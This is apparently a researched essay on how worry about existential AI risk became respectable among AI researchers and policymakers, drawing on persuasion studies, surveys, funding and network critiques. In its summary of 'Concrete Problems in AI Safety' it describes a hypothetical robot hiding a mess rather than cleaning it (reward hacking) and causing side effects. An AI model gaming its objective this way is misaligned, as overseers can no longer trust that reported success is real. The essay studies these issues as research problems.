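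In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told some students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam the next year, and told others that it might do so in ten years. The first group, who would have to take the exam, responded mainly to the quality of the arguments for it, while the second responded mainly to the expertise of the source. An AI researcher deciding whether to change projects is more like the first group, and a newspaper reader is more like the second. If the result carries over, Russell's reputation should have mattered less to his colleagues, whom he most wanted to persuade, than to newspaper readers.

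Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, came closest to testing this on AI researchers. They randomly chose authors from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2021, and about 28 people read or watched all eight pieces in a fixed order. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking.

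| Rank | Author and piece | Author's background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Machine-learning professor |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Not an AI researcher, but had interviewed about 100 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Researcher in language processing |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Researcher at OpenAI |
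| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI professor |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Safety researcher, formerly at OpenAI |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Analyst at Open Philanthropy |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy |

The two people from outside technical research who argued directly for the danger came last, and readers repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophy and speculation. But fame within the field did not decide the ratings. Russell came fifth, behind Steinhardt, who had been a graduate student when Russell wrote his piece. Readers agreed with Russell more than with Cotra or Carlsmith but found him no more informative than Cotra, which is unsurprising because his piece was a short comment and eight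 years old.

The differences at the top were also small. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4. A commenter on Gates and Burns calculated that if readers liked the two equally, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that the pieces differed in content as well as authorship. In the discussion of Gates and Burns's post, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's series makes no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentions alignment, so participants may have preferred the less alarming pieces. Another reader suspected that a claim sounds insightful from someone respected and "speculative" from a stranger, and proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that there would be enough time, money or access to researchers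 to do this. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment since. Grace's 2016 survey had attributed Russell's argument to him by name, so it couldn't separate the effect of his name from that of his argument either.

Etzioni's reactions to Russell and Musk offer a rougher comparison. In November 2016 he was delighted to find so much agreement with Russell and Dafoe. The following year, Musk warned American state governors about AI. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* reported that Etzioni called Musk's "obsession" with the existential threat a distraction from the issues of jobs and weapons. Musk had put the danger far more strongly than Russell, so his lack of standing in AI is only one possible reason Etzioni was harsher toward him.

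### The public and governments

In the public debate, fame mattered more than expertise in AI. In December 2014, a month before the open letter, the article for the World Economic Forum attributed the media's interest to Musk, to Hawking and to Bostrom's book. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced such warnings in the press from 2014 to 2018 and their influence on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the people behind them "expanding experts", because their authority in one subject had spread to another, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. If Galanos is right, the warnings reached governments without much help from people in the field.

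*Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by contrast, reports that people who worked on AI had contributed to more than 30 national and international strategies, and that the European Commission was likely to base regulation on guidelines they had helped to write. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Galanos studied warnings about an existential threat and the other paper covers AI policy as a whole. A computer scientist can influence a government's privacy rules, for example, without changing its opinion about extinction.

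### Speaking against the field's interest

People are more believable when they argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal who argued that courts should have more power was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor, but he persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that courts should have less.

It is reasonable to give an insider's endorsement more weight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that long-term AI risk is serious. An insider who could lose colleagues' goodwill speaks up with probability 0.30 if it is serious and 0.05 if it isn't. After hearing him, the listener should raise the estimate to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86 per cent. For an author who gains readers by raising the alarm, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.6, and hearing him raises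 the estimate only to 57 per cent. An insider's silence is weak evidence against serious risk, lowering the estimate only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or 42 per cent.

Insiders did have something to lose. In a talk titled *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos described researchers in symbolic AI, who program machines with explicit rules, as wary after "AI winters", when funding had dried up. LeCun had the same fear about hype. But from January 2015 FLI was offering grants, so an insider could also gain by speaking up. If this raises the insider's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the listener's estimate falls from 86 to 67 per cent. For this reason, Horvitz's panel of 2008 and Russell's Beijing talk of 2013 deserve more weight than anything an insider said after Musk's gift. It is hard to judge how much weight the article by Dietterich and Horvitz deserves, because reassuring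 the public and asking for research money both suited the field.

Russell suspected that "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against attack, had distorted some colleagues' judgement. *Book Review*, Alexander's review of *Human Compatible*, quotes his attack on the first AI100 report, which said in 2016 that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found no argument for this in the report and compared the claim to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

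Horvitz had founded AI100 partly to study loss of control, so critics of the research could also draw authority from institutions founded by insiders who supported it. Russell's guess about motives does not answer those critics, and a sceptic could make a similar guess about a professor whose centre depended on a donor worried about AI.

### Students, journals and conferences

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005) that new schools of thought develop much as social movements do. They argued that a new school is more likely to arise when high-status scholars object to the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, if its members regularly meet potential recruits, and if they present their ideas in a way that fits what the field already cares about. Senior scholars are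 well placed to lead because they can survive the damage to their careers.

Russell fits this description closely. He objected to the way the field defined its goal, he had a secure post, and he could offer students a place to work and supervise their doctorates, which an outsider could not do even with better papers. AAAI's workshop and magazine likewise gave ideas from MIRI and FHI a venue that neither could have created on its own. The order of events fits less well, because insiders joined a movement that outsiders had begun. MIRI was at work long before any high-status researcher took up the cause.

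About six months before the San Juan conference, Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, interviewed Frickel about his theory of intellectual movements (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, 2014). Frickel told him that scientists were largely mistaken to think that the best ideas win, and that winning ideas are those "whose champions strategically organize support". Muehlhauser called the theory's propositions a starting point based on case studies, and Frickel said that such studies do not produce general knowledge. None of this proves that anyone followed Frickel's theory, but outsiders had evidently thought about how to win over a field as well as about whether they were right.

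Academic access probably mattered most for a few years. Campos and Schiff's chapter on donors, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describes how philanthropists later paid for online courses, forums without formal peer review, and programmes that paired newcomers with mentors. Because no degree in the subject existed, funders had to choose people without the usual academic signs of quality. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. AI research was also moving out of the universities. OpenAI, for example, produced the first GPT language model in 2018. Newcomers who could join a company or a mentoring programme needed a professor's approval less.

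### The worry as a set of technical problems

Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman and two others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. It probably did more than any other paper to turn the concern into ordinary research, though Russell, Horvitz and Dietterich did not write it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda.

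"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (negative side effects), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It has to learn what its owner wants without asking about every object it finds (scalable oversight), and to experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). It also has to cope when it moves from an office to a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift). The vase is a variable that the designer left out of the robot's objective, as in Russell's comment on Edge, and the move to the factory floor raises the problem that Dietterich had called unknown unknowns.

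Campos and Schiff consider empirical research of this kind one of the main reasons AI safety entered mainstream academia. If they are right, colleagues cared more about a good statement of the problem than about an eminent sponsor, since several of the six authors were early in their careers. All six were trained in the field, though, and probably could not have written the paper otherwise.

Researchers needed technical problems they could work on with their existing methods, ideally by running an experiment. MIRI's work on shutdown buttons and self-trusting proofs was as technical as anything in the 2016 paper, but GiveWell noted that it used more formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning did. Amodei and Steinhardt had already offered GiveWell a list of problems that fit existing methods in 2015, including how to learn values from people instead of writing them down and how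 to build systems that detect when they may be wrong.

This kind of translation can also lose the original concern. A commenter on Gates and Burns worried that gentler introductions would persuade more people but lead them to work on topics that matter less for human survival. Dietterich is partly an example, because he set aside the concern about a machine with the wrong objective.

### What else was happening

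Selman attributed the change of mood to progress in machine perception. That progress may explain why researchers became willing to discuss long-term risk, but it does not explain which of them became alarmed. If progress alone had persuaded people, those closest to it should have been the most worried, yet LeCun and Ng, who both worked on deep learning, were the sceptics journalists quoted most.

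It also makes later changes hard to interpret. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of the machine-learning researchers in a later survey wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, against 47 per cent in 2016, but cautions that the two surveys defined safety differently. Even if the rise is real, it came after several years in which AI improved, donors spent more and insiders spoke up, and the survey figures cannot show how much each contributed.

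Donors' money came both before and after the insiders' endorsement. Tallinn paid for the conference that led to the open letter, and Musk cited the letter when he announced his gift. Campos and Schiff call 2015 a turning point largely because of Musk, and report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023. They think it is hard to overstate how important that money was. But MIRI had run on private donations for more than a decade without becoming respectable among AI researchers, so money alone was not enough.

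Much of what the insiders endorsed came from Bostrom's book. Russell's short comment on Edge largely restated the case that Omohundro and Bostrom had made. Asking whether endorsement counted for more than argument is therefore slightly misleading, because Russell would have had much less to endorse without the outsiders' arguments.

Outsiders also did most of the organising. Tegmark and Tallinn brought the researchers to San Juan, and the connections went back further. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor. By 2015 both founders sat on the San Juan conference's scientific committee as leading figures in AI, a standing they owed to their results, though an outsider had helped them get funding.

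Campos and Schiff explain that donors in this field judge a grant by what would have happened without it. By that test, Russell seems to have mattered more than the other signatories. FLI could have lost almost any one signature from the letter without much harm, but Open Philanthropy knew of nobody comparable to him who could have led a centre like CHAI.

### A small funded network

Some scholars attribute the new respectability to a small, well-funded group. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They say the community maintains itself through forums, career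 advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and government.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises the related criticism that these ties made the group ideologically homogeneous and excluded outsiders. The introduction to the journal issue that includes the paper by Ahmed and her colleagues goes further, claiming that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

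Some evidence from 2014 to 2017 supports this. The same few people held several roles. Russell sat on FLI's board while holding one of its grants, and Muehlhauser moved from MIRI to GiveWell. But much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe is more recent, such as the money that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022. The network also cannot explain Horvitz's involvement, since he commissioned the AAAI panel years before Musk or Open Philanthropy spent anything on the subject and helped pay for AI100 himself.

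*Activism by the AI Community* treats the same events as the AI community's own achievements, including the open letter, CHAI, and the Asilomar principles, which several thousand AI researchers signed after an FLI conference in January 2017. The signatures show that support extended well beyond the organisers' friends, but they do not show who chose the subject, and most of FLI's founders came from outside AI research.

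Another reply to the charge of a monoculture comes from a review of peer-reviewed research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports that the literature covers a wide range of risks, so the field should not be equated with existential risk from advanced AI. This only partly answers the critics, who were also concerned with forums and funders, which a review of journal and conference papers leaves out.

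*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. This would make it less important to know who funded the research, though it would not make the funding more diverse.

### Whether credentials should persuade

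People who cannot check an argument themselves have good reason to look to those who can. Russell's support for Omohundro's reasoning showed that an expert on rational decision-making had found no elementary mistake in it. But such expertise covers only part of the question. Dietterich himself said that the people who develop a technology may be poor judges of how others will use it, and researchers' forecasts in Grace's survey differed by decades depending on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations.

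Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI neglect the simple safety rule that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. Two experts might agree that the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred and still disagree about whether to prepare for it. A doctorate in AI does not qualify either of them to decide that for everyone else. But the rule is hard to apply without a probability, and the insiders never supplied one.

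The number of experts matters less than how independently they reached their views. Suppose each expert who examines the argument and accepts it doubles the odds that it is sound. Ten who did so independently would multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine accepted it only because the first had, all ten together would just double them. The researchers in San Juan were not fully independent, since they had heard the same talks and many knew one another. The sceptics had the same weakness in 2015, when many articles quoted the same two researchers, Ng and LeCun.

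In *Book Review*, Alexander half-jokingly quotes Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The law makes some sense, since one plausible route is enough to make a disaster possible, while a sceptic has to rule out every route. But many things are possible, and an expert who says only that a disaster is possible hasn't said how much anyone should spend on preventing it.

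Alexander valued *Human Compatible* partly because its existence was a "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took the subject seriously. He thought it served this purpose better than *Superintelligence* because Russell's expertise was more relevant than Bostrom's. He also observed that Russell was defending a much weaker proposition, which did not include Bostrom's very rapid takeoffs. Readers who trust *Human Compatible* because Russell wrote it are therefore accepting less than Bostrom asked them to believe.
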